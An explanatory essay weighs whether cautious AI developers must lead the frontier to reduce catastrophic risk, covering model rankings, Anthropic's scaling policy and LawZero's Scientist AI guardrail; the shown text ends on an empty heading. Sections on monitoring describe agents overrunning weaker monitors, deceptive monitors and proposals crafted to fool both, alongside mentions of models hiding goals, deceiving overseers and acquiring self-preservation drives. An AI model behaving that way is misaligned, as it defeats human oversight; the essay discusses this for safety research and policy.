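# Careful AI developers that stay in business but stop setting the frontier

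## Staying in business and setting the frontier are different things

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train large AI systems. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, reason, produce software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. Some companies that build these systems think they could one day cause a catastrophe. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes two ways this could happen. A system might strategically pursue dangerous goals, or it might make an innocent mistake where the stakes are very high. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

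A careful AI developer can spend money and time on precautions that its rivals skip. It may still stay in business by covering its costs or keeping its funders for years, whatever its technical rank. It may also set the frontier by building the most capable systems, or ones close enough that rivals must respond to them. A company could sell a dependable second-rank model to banks for twenty years without ever setting the frontier.

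| | Sets the frontier | Does not set the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives** | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Cohere (Canada); for years, Aleph Alpha (Germany) |
| **Fails** | No clear case by December 2026 | Inflection AI (United States), in 2024 |

Cohere and Aleph Alpha found business and government customers even though their models were well short of the best. Inflection AI made a chatbot called Pi until March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Inflection had failed as a builder of leading models, but it stayed in business by turning to business software.

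The cell is probably empty because frontier systems cost so much that a developer whose funders leave soon loses its rank too. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as having been one bear market away from falling behind. OpenAI comes closest to belonging in the cell. By Pejic's figures, its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was 24 times Anthropic's, on revenue of $10 billion, but it counts as surviving because its investors have stayed.

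Google fell behind the frontier in 2026, but its search and cloud businesses meant that nobody worried about its solvency. For more than seven months that year, it released no proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. Its older large model scored 30 on an index that combines test results into one number, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a report by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis. On September 30, Google's new Gemini 4 Argon drew level with GPT-6 Astra.

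### Where the frontier is

Rankings of AI models change too fast to settle who sets the frontier. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra was second with 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day with 59 points, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By November 17, Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61, two points more than Carbon, but came third. It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, by the count in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). On a separate index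 kept by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but no later model up to mid-2026 led for much more than three months.

Rank also depends on what the tester measures. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis's index in September. Four weeks later, after Artificial Analysis had dropped three of its tests and added or revised five others, they scored 50 and 57. Even a model that leads overall can be mediocre at something important. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 at programming, and on one test of office work Artificial Analysis placed it behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scored 13 points lower on the overall index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee at Epoch AI, reports the same sort of split between OpenAI's model and an earlier Claude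 Fable.

By late November 2026, evaluations disagreed about whether Anthropic or OpenAI had the better top model. Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's higher. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's higher on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, though they thought it was poor at software engineering. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the two companies were tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's index.

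These rankings all leave out models that outsiders cannot test, which is the more serious problem for anyone interested in catastrophic risk. Months before any customer sees its strongest system, a developer may be using it internally to help build a successor. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

The best public glimpse of an unreleased model came on November 22, when OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It charts the company's own measurements of log-perplexity for its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts, on average, the next piece of a text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Parekh read the chart as showing about 0.76 for OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 0.73 for an unreleased one. Cotra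 and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's figure had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before. The gap of 0.03 therefore equals about ten weeks of progress at the recent pace, or well over a year at the earlier one. This is rough arithmetic on values read from a chart, but it suggests that the best system in existence is better than any on sale.

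Outsiders cannot make the same calculation across companies, because each developer measures perplexity on its own collection of text. Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model gains from the later stage of training, in which it learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), pointed this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published his own company's curve in reply. Evaluators with inside access see more than the public does but cannot always share it. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. Redacting it may well be a sensible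 precaution, but it also makes it harder to tell where the frontier is.

So it is safer to think of the frontier as a small group than as a single leader. In December 2026 the group was Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commentators narrow it further but disagree on how. Parekh wrote in late November that the race was between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Pejic wrote eight days later that it was between Anthropic and Google. Pejic was judging who could raise enough money to keep going, while Parekh was mostly comparing the companies as they were at the time.

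Anthropic is on both lists. People usually have it in mind when they ask whether caution reduces a developer's influence. On the present evidence it both survives and leads, so it would be false to say that it has already lost its influence through caution. Pejic puts its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion and its share of business spending on direct access to language models at 55%, though the second figure comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. It was still making an operating loss, but its stock market debut and a private placement together raised $107 billion.

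Caution may still put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed laws that would slow frontier development and described first steps the company had taken towards following them voluntarily. If Anthropic keeps to limits that its rivals ignore, it could lose its place at the frontier. That is hypothetical for Anthropic, but Cohere has been in business for years without setting the frontier.

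### Costly safety and two kinds of trust

Plenty of safety work pays for itself. *Core views* observes that methods for making models more helpful and honest are often economically valuable, and a rival will adopt those methods for its own reasons. Costly safety consists of precautions that leave a developer with less money, speed or capability than rivals that don't take them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chose to use it for safety research instead of selling it. The company began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. This is his account of his own firm,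 and we can't know what an earlier launch would have earned.

Costly safety is hard to sell because most of the people it protects are not customers. Suppose a developer uses a tenth of its computing power to check whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon, and raises its prices to pay for the checks. If they prevent an epidemic, everyone who would have caught the disease benefits, including people who have never used AI and people who bought a cheaper model from a careless competitor. A hospital that buys from the careful developer pays the higher price but gets the same protection from the epidemic as a hospital that doesn't. Economists call this a positive externality, and they usually predict that a market will supply too little of it. Buyers' interests do partly overlap with everyone else's, since a company that lets an AI agent run its computers also wants the agent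 to obey instructions. The overlap shrinks as the harm grows and affects more strangers.

People mean different things when they call an AI supplier "trusted". A bank's purchasing department usually means that the supplier protects the bank's data, complies with the rules and delivers a reliable product. Someone worried about catastrophe means that the supplier makes one less likely. A supplier can easily meet the bank's requirements without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

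Reliability is a good example because testers can measure it. Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each guessed on 50%. That difference should matter a great deal to a law firm, but it is almost no evidence of which of the three companies would notice that a model was deceiving its overseers, or would stop training if it noticed. Similarly, software that customers can run on their own machines keeps their secrets in-house but does not change the risk from the world's strongest systems.

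Buyers can also check ordinary trustworthiness much more easily than they can check catastrophic risk. They can audit a supplier's data handling, write penalties into the contract and count the outages. The evidence about catastrophic risk is mostly inside the company, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on there. A large market share is therefore good evidence that customers are satisfied, but weak evidence about anything else.

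### How a developer could affect the risk

There are five routes by which a single developer could plausibly raise or lower catastrophic risk:

- It can make its own systems less likely to cause a catastrophe or to help somebody else cause one.
- It can change its rivals' practice, if they copy its precautions to win over staff, customers or the public (Anthropic's name for this hope is the "race to the top").
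- It can do research on how to make AI systems safe, or how to tell that they are not, and publish the results for others to use.
- It can influence the law, by showing that a precaution is workable and arguing that everyone should have to take it.
- It can alter the speed of the race, since a strong new system pushes competitors to hurry and a delayed one may give them room to wait.

A developer directly controls only its own systems. Its effect on other developers' safety is spillover, which can be harmful. Amodei himself acknowledges that although a leading company can pull others towards good practice more strongly, being ahead also accelerates the field.

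The three main positions on careful developers differ in how much weight they give each route. The first is that a careful developer must be at the frontier to matter, because the dangerous systems are there and rivals and governments are watching it. The second is that a developer behind the frontier can still reduce risk through research, example and political argument that don't depend on having the best model. The third is that staying at the frontier for safety's sake makes things worse, because one more strong competitor speeds up the race, which adds more risk than its precautions can remove.

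## The case that a careful developer must be at the frontier to matter

People who hold this position usually think that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever a careful company does. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If he is right, a careful company that stays out of the race gives up its influence over how others build dangerous systems without preventing those systems from being built.

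The bluntest version of this case is the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, attributed it to Anthropic in October 2026, in a list of complaints that the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's longer statements are more careful and more convincing.

### Research on the strongest models

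Anthropic wrote in *Core views* that a major reason for its existence was the need to do safety research on frontier systems. It conceded that experimental research doesn't automatically need them, since small models might have been good enough, but it gave four reasons for thinking they aren't:

- Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. A model too weak to plan a deception can't teach anyone much about catching one.
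- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge.
- The models that worry people most are future ones, so researchers need to know how methods and behaviour change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce compelling evidence of it.

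Anthropic added that, besides research, somebody has to know how to build the latest safety methods into real products quickly, and that a company learns this by making the products.

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, took the argument further the next year in *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024), which gave his own opinion and not a company commitment. He thought Anthropic would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it ran short of computing power, botched a training run or missed a change in methods. Staying close to the frontier was therefore "perhaps our top priority" until AI could do any job that a person can do remotely. He also expected AI to do much of the later safety research. If adequate safeguards exist by the time AI is broadly superhuman, he wrote, it will probably be because AI has sped up the work on them. On that view, a developer with weak models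 would also be at a disadvantage in safety research.

Some of these reasons have held up better than others. Constitutional AI already worked on the models that Anthropic had in 2023, so a developer well behind the frontier in December 2026, with much stronger models, can use it too. The worry about new dangers still applies, because new dangers can appear as the frontier advances. If models become able to hide their goals at some level of ability, a developer six months behind will meet the problem six months after the leaders have deployed such a model.

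The research needs access to the strongest models, but building them is only one way to get it. Anthropic has given METR and other outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). METR can therefore study frontier models without training any. But this arrangement depends on the developer's permission, which a company that owns the model doesn't need.

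### Rivals, recruits and governments

The race to the top depends on rivals copying a careful company's practices, and competition for recruits is one way to make them do so. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

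A leader presumably does this better because more of the people rivals want to hire would like to work there. Bowman also argues that a company that stays at or near the frontier while being demonstrably safe can disprove the claim that such a level of safety is impossible or commercially impractical. Rivals can dismiss a slow company's precautions by pointing out that it is slow.

Amodei made the same point when he answered Calvin on October 21, 2026. He wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported him as saying that the strategy works only at the frontier, which is a stronger claim than he made. Amodei rejects that reading in a footnote to his November essay, where he says that the race to the top still works to some extent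 for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. He also admits in the essay that leading speeds up the field. Anthropic had foreseen this danger in 2023, when *Core views* warned against safety-motivated research that hastens the deployment of dangerous technology.

Anthropic's history fits the milder claim. It published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, while OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, and other developers later published similar policies. But Anthropic was not far behind at the time, so this is a reason to think that a developer in second place can matter, and very little evidence about one in tenth place.

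A developer may not need the best model to influence governments. CA23 (2026), an anonymous critic of Anthropic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A profitable company can pay for lobbyists and employ many voters even if its models are second-rank. But it may lack first-hand knowledge of the newest dangers, and the credibility to tell lawmakers that a precaution is workable on the most capable systems.

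The argument about time is harder to rebut. Only the developer with the best system can directly slow or halt the frontier by waiting to build a better one, and only until a rival catches up. If a developer a year behind waits, the frontier moves on as before. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by the time the company would most want to stop and work on safety.

### What Anthropic promises about pausing alone

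The same reasoning now shapes Anthropic's safety framework, the published policy that links dangerous capabilities to precautions. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. As Bowman described it in 2024, the company would test how dangerous a model could be without safeguards. If it could not fully and demonstrably deal with the danger, it would pause deployment, further scaling or both.

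Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 24, 2026) dropped the unconditional promise. It attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the risk to the world depends on several developers and none can achieve alone the safety that all of them could achieve together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

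Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, keeps the passage. It seems to have still been current in mid-November, when the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap is widest for AI that can dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete records of its critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and report on its progress. It could do all of this and still be unable to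 make the strong argument. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grades itself against them, but the goals are not hard commitments.

Appendix A contains the promises that depend on competitors. The two strictest concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind the best models by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

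| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clearly no competitor is about to | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay as needed until it can |
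| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close competitor with poor safety. This is the case that most worries people about an AI race, and the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by promising to pause. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

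The gap is now real. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the automated-research threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the assessment was about a single model and the statement to investors was about where the research is going. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

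Anthropic told investors that it was still working out the implications. Outside evaluators disagree about whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the better model, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The strictest promise in the appendix therefore probably doesn't bind it. The promise to match careful competitors would bind Anthropic only if it had strong evidence that all of them could show they had contained the risk.

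### How much the argument can justify

The strict claim that a careful developer *must* be at the frontier to matter is wrong. It holds only if every one of these arguments works, because a developer still matters if it can do useful research, set an example or help to pass a law from further back. Amodei already concedes this for the race to the top in his footnote, and outside evaluators are a partial exception to the argument about research.

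The milder claim, that a careful developer can do much more good at the frontier, is much more plausible. But its defenders must weigh the extra good against the harm from speeding everyone up, and nobody has measured either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Anthropic as running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top on safety, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks the precautions Anthropic is aiming for are still woefully inadequate, which makes this a bad trade. Someone who thought they were nearly sufficient could accept all his facts and reach the opposite conclusion.

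The policy's argument against pausing alone also rests on unproven assumptions. When one of three frontier developers pauses, the faster of the other two sets the pace, and it might be nearly as careful as the one that stopped. The pause does harm only if the remaining developers are much less safe, or if the careful one falls too far behind to return to the frontier. A two-year pause is much more likely to put it that far behind than a six-week pause, but the argument doesn't distinguish between them.

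A company can also use the argument to excuse almost any cut in safety. Suppose a precaution would take two months and the nearest rival is six weeks behind. By this argument, the company should skip the precaution, because taking it would mean losing the lead and some of the company's power to make everyone safer later. The same reasoning applies to the next precaution. The loss of rank always looks certain, while the accident the precaution would have prevented may never happen. A company that always reasoned this way would keep only the precautions it could take without losing its lead, and rivals would find little in its practice worth copying.

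Bowman addressed this in 2024 by making staying close to the frontier subject to "potentially very demanding constraints" from the safety policy, which then included a rule for pausing regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic has since removed the rule, so his argument no longer has a fixed limit. In the policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. For sabotage by the AI systems themselves, it promises to report on the risk and says it expects to meet the standard it recommends to the industry, but doesn't guarantee it. Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though he gives no test for deciding that.

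Critics have noticed that this reasoning is convenient for the developers who use it. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it "license to aggressively favor its business". Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether being safer than the competition can justify building a technology that threatens everyone, but he insists that anyone who builds it on those grounds has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

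Anthropic partly accepts that duty in its policy. The policy allows marginal risk analysis, in which the company argues that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway. The danger is that each of three equally risky developers could truthfully say that the world would be nearly as dangerous without it, and all three would carry on. So when Anthropic relies partly on this comparison to justify going ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry, it has to explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission, must both approve. These rules make the excuse more visible and harder to use, but they don't rule it out.

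### The choices that cost Anthropic money

Amodei answers the charge of convenience by pointing to the company's record. He gave Calvin a list of nine things Anthropic had done in the previous year at a commercial cost. It had helped pass SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. According to Constantin's account of the reply, its safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against the company. It had refused to sell to firms under Chinese control, supported limits on chip exports and fallen out with the US Department of War. The list also includes the delayed release of its Mythos models, its detailed safety reports, a policy essay and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

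Calvin's own list is split about evenly between growth and safety policy. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a chip design team at Anthropic, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the end of the unconditional promise to pause. Amodei replied that the growth was ordinary business that predated his call to slow the frontier, and that the safety policy needed the flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled some other matters better, including the remark about second place.

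Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's choices cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Some may also have helped it. Limits on chip exports, for instance, hold back Chinese competitors. Still, a company that cared only about rank would have made fewer than nine expensive decisions, so they are good evidence that Anthropic hasn't used the argument for staying at the frontier to excuse everything.

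The nine choices are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a precaution meant losing its place at the frontier, because it was still there after making all of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing for its share sale as ruling out slowing down alone, apart from letting in outside evaluators. On his reading, Anthropic also makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

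A month later, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down a little by itself. It was holding back a new model for six weeks and limiting its employees' use of it, because the safeguards against misuse and unauthorized actions were not good enough. It would also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones. CyberScoop thought he was nudging competitors towards a larger halt and suggesting that Anthropic wouldn't stand by while they passed it. He also said Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Because OpenAI is about level with Anthropic, an extension would test Anthropic's priorities better than most of the choices on his list.

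## The case that a careful developer can reduce risk from behind

Amodei concedes in his footnote that the race to the top "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't leading, but he doesn't say how far behind a company can fall before this stops being true. Two of the mechanisms in his essay barely depend on the company's rank. Rivals can adopt a safety technique once anyone has published it, and a detailed public analysis of a danger helps governments and voters no matter who wrote it.

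A developer off the frontier has at least five ways to reduce the risk from systems it didn't build:

- It can publish a safety technique that the leaders adopt, much as Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt. The technique has to work on models stronger than the ones its inventor tested, and it has to cost the leaders little.
- It can show that a precaution is workable, so that rivals can't call it impossible. Its own system has to be close enough to theirs for the comparison to be fair.
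- It can sell tools that monitor other developers' models. The leaders have to let the tools in and act on the warnings, and the tools have to recognise what a stronger model is doing.
- It can take customers from riskier suppliers. Its product has to be good enough to switch to, and the lost sales have to slow the supplier down or change how it behaves.
- It can remain available as an alternative for governments after a disaster. It has to survive until then and be able to replace the systems they no longer trust.

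Taking customers is probably the least promising of these. A follower that won $1 billion a quarter in sales from OpenAI would take about a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, but the investors who already cover its losses could replace the money. The buyers most willing to switch suppliers for safety are also the least likely to be using a careless one.

### LawZero and the Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is the fullest attempt at the other four. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, founded it in June 2025. By April 2026 it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026), a summary of Wiblin's interview with Bengio for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

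Bengio's complaint is about how developers train today's models. They first train a model to imitate human writing, then reward it for results that people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that both stages can produce goals nobody chose. Imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards favour answers that steer people over answers that are true. LawZero's alternative, the Scientist AI, is a system that estimates what is true and has no stake in what happens next. The design has four steps:

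1. LawZero sorts the training text. It records measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as something a particular person said. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes a record that somebody made the claim.
2. It trains a predictor to explain those records. To explain the web page, the predictor has to put a probability on the Earth being flat, and a false belief fits the rest of the evidence better. Users can then ask what is true instead of what a person would say.
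3. It never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, only for how well it explains a fixed set of data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. LawZero's rule, which it calls consequence-invariance, removes the reward for that sort of accuracy.
4. It puts a guardrail around the predictor. Before releasing an answer, ordinary software asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is otherwise. If the difference is too large, the software withholds the answer.

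In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would make a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that releasing that estimate would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, releasing the estimate would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, from 1:99 to 3:7, so the guardrail would block it.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training goes wrong. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of a chosen harm above a safety threshold. The limit is:

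chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group all the predictors that training could start from by how well each fits the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and C to be small because training never rewards the harm.

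Nobody has measured either number for a real system, so the proof is a good reason to run the experiment but not yet a reason to trust the product. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting of text must achieve but don't supply a finished method, and they acknowledge that consequence-invariance is difficult to test from a system's behaviour. The proof also covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that someone builds on top.

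### Monitoring a stronger model

LawZero wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail on other developers' AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and the guardrail would stop the agent if it was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) treats this as a complement to independent verification and operational controls.

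But a developer behind the frontier will usually have a monitor weaker than the models it watches. Bengio (2025) accepts much of this objection. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he predicted that very powerful agents would eventually overrun the weak monitors that companies use. He doesn't think a company can solve the problem by using its best agent as the monitor, because that agent might be deceptive too, like a corrupt prison guard.

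He gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why the Scientist AI could do better. A guardrail needs less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. It can also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and reject an action when that estimate is low. A developer can train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

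Training the monitor and the agent together is the best of these answers, but a company that sells a monitor for somebody else's agent can't do it. Bengio himself calls the fully adversarial case hopeless, since no guardrail is perfect and a clever enough opponent will find the gap. His proof doesn't cover this case because it excludes adversarial queries. A monitor that rejects uncertain cases will also block more harmless work the further it is behind the agent, which will make customers more tempted to switch it off.

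A weaker monitor can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a leader's own monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and LawZero's misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 5% of dangerous actions get past both. If the agent has learned to write proposals that fool both, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the second monitor would add nothing. Wiblin suggested in the interview that a much less intelligent judge might be worth having simply because its makers had built it differently, and Bengio agreed.

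The monitor also has to run inside the leading developers, because a tool that only customers install would miss whatever the leaders do with their unreleased models. Governments could force the leaders to let outsiders in. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor is not a monitor that can block an agent's actions, but the order makes leaders let in people who don't build frontier models.

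### What the leaders would have to pay

Leaders in a close race will adopt only safety measures that take few resources. Wiblin estimated that a developer would need twice as much computing power to have a monitor as capable as its agent, because it would have to train two models. Bengio said this was roughly right. A leader that trained the second model would have less computing power for its next agent than a rival that didn't.

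Bengio replies that the Scientist AI can use the same kinds of neural network, training techniques and raw text as ordinary models, and needs only a different training objective and a different way of presenting the data. He therefore doesn't expect it to cost significantly more to train than an ordinary model of the same size. LawZero is starting with the guardrail partly because companies can add it to existing systems without rebuilding them. Bengio also expects the design to make models more capable, since it forces them to reason in steps that they can check.

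Wiblin doubted this, because companies would presumably be investing heavily in a method that gave them better models. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too absorbed in short-term competition to pay attention to a different approach. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the mathematical paper on July 2, so the first reason no longer applies. The second is a bigger problem for any follower with a good idea, because even an inexpensive technique can require more attention than a leader will give it.

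LawZero hopes that experiments will get that attention. It plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to train larger existing models further with its own objective, which is much cheaper than starting from scratch but loses the mathematical guarantee. If its models deceive less without being less capable, rivals will find it harder to say that honest AI is impractical.

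Bengio says that most open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, do worse on standard tests after a little further training on anything at all. He suspects that their developers fitted them too closely to the tests. This already makes it hard to tell whether LawZero's method has damaged a model's abilities or only undone that fitting. Success with small models would also not resolve Anthropic's old worry that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.

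Good results from LawZero could still matter to governments, even if it sells nothing to a frontier developer. Bengio thinks governments avoid regulating AI because they fear giving other countries an advantage. He thinks a demonstrably safe way to build competent AI would make regulation much easier.

### Arriving in time

Wiblin reports that critics also worry the Scientist AI will arrive too late, because frontier capabilities advance quickly and are expensive to match. The guardrail might be ready fairly soon, but companies mostly want agents, and LawZero's design for a safe agent is at an earlier stage.

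The idea is to ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and to choose actions on that basis. Some critics think this shows there was never much difference between predicting and acting. One commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* pointed out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone uses its ratings to choose moves. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might answer with a plan that includes building an agent. LawZero's answer is to put the choice of actions in separate code that people can inspect, with the guardrail checking it. This makes the agency visible but doesn't prove that the agent is safe, and LawZero lists agents as current research.

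An agent would also need about as much computing power as the best models use. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his "little nonprofit" couldn't provide it, so companies, governments or philanthropists would have to pay. LawZero's full plan therefore requires a frontier system, which LawZero must either build itself or persuade somebody else to build.

Bengio answers the charge of lateness by saying he wants a research programme with an "anytime answer". LawZero would release a rough guardrail early, even if it didn't meet all the conditions of the proof, and use the time this gained to develop something better. He admits that nothing guarantees success, but thinks the stakes justify the attempt. This is a reasonable defence of the guardrail but a weaker defence of the agent. In April he expected the engineering to take the coming year or two, but by November Anthropic was telling investors that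 it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Bengio considers such research the most dangerous use of an AI system that nobody can trust.

Wiblin raised a different problem with waiting for a better design. If ordinary fixes to existing models would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, a perfect new design could remove only the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio answered that the world can do both for a fraction of what companies already spend. He is probably right about the money, but the same researchers can't work on both at once.

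### An alternative for governments

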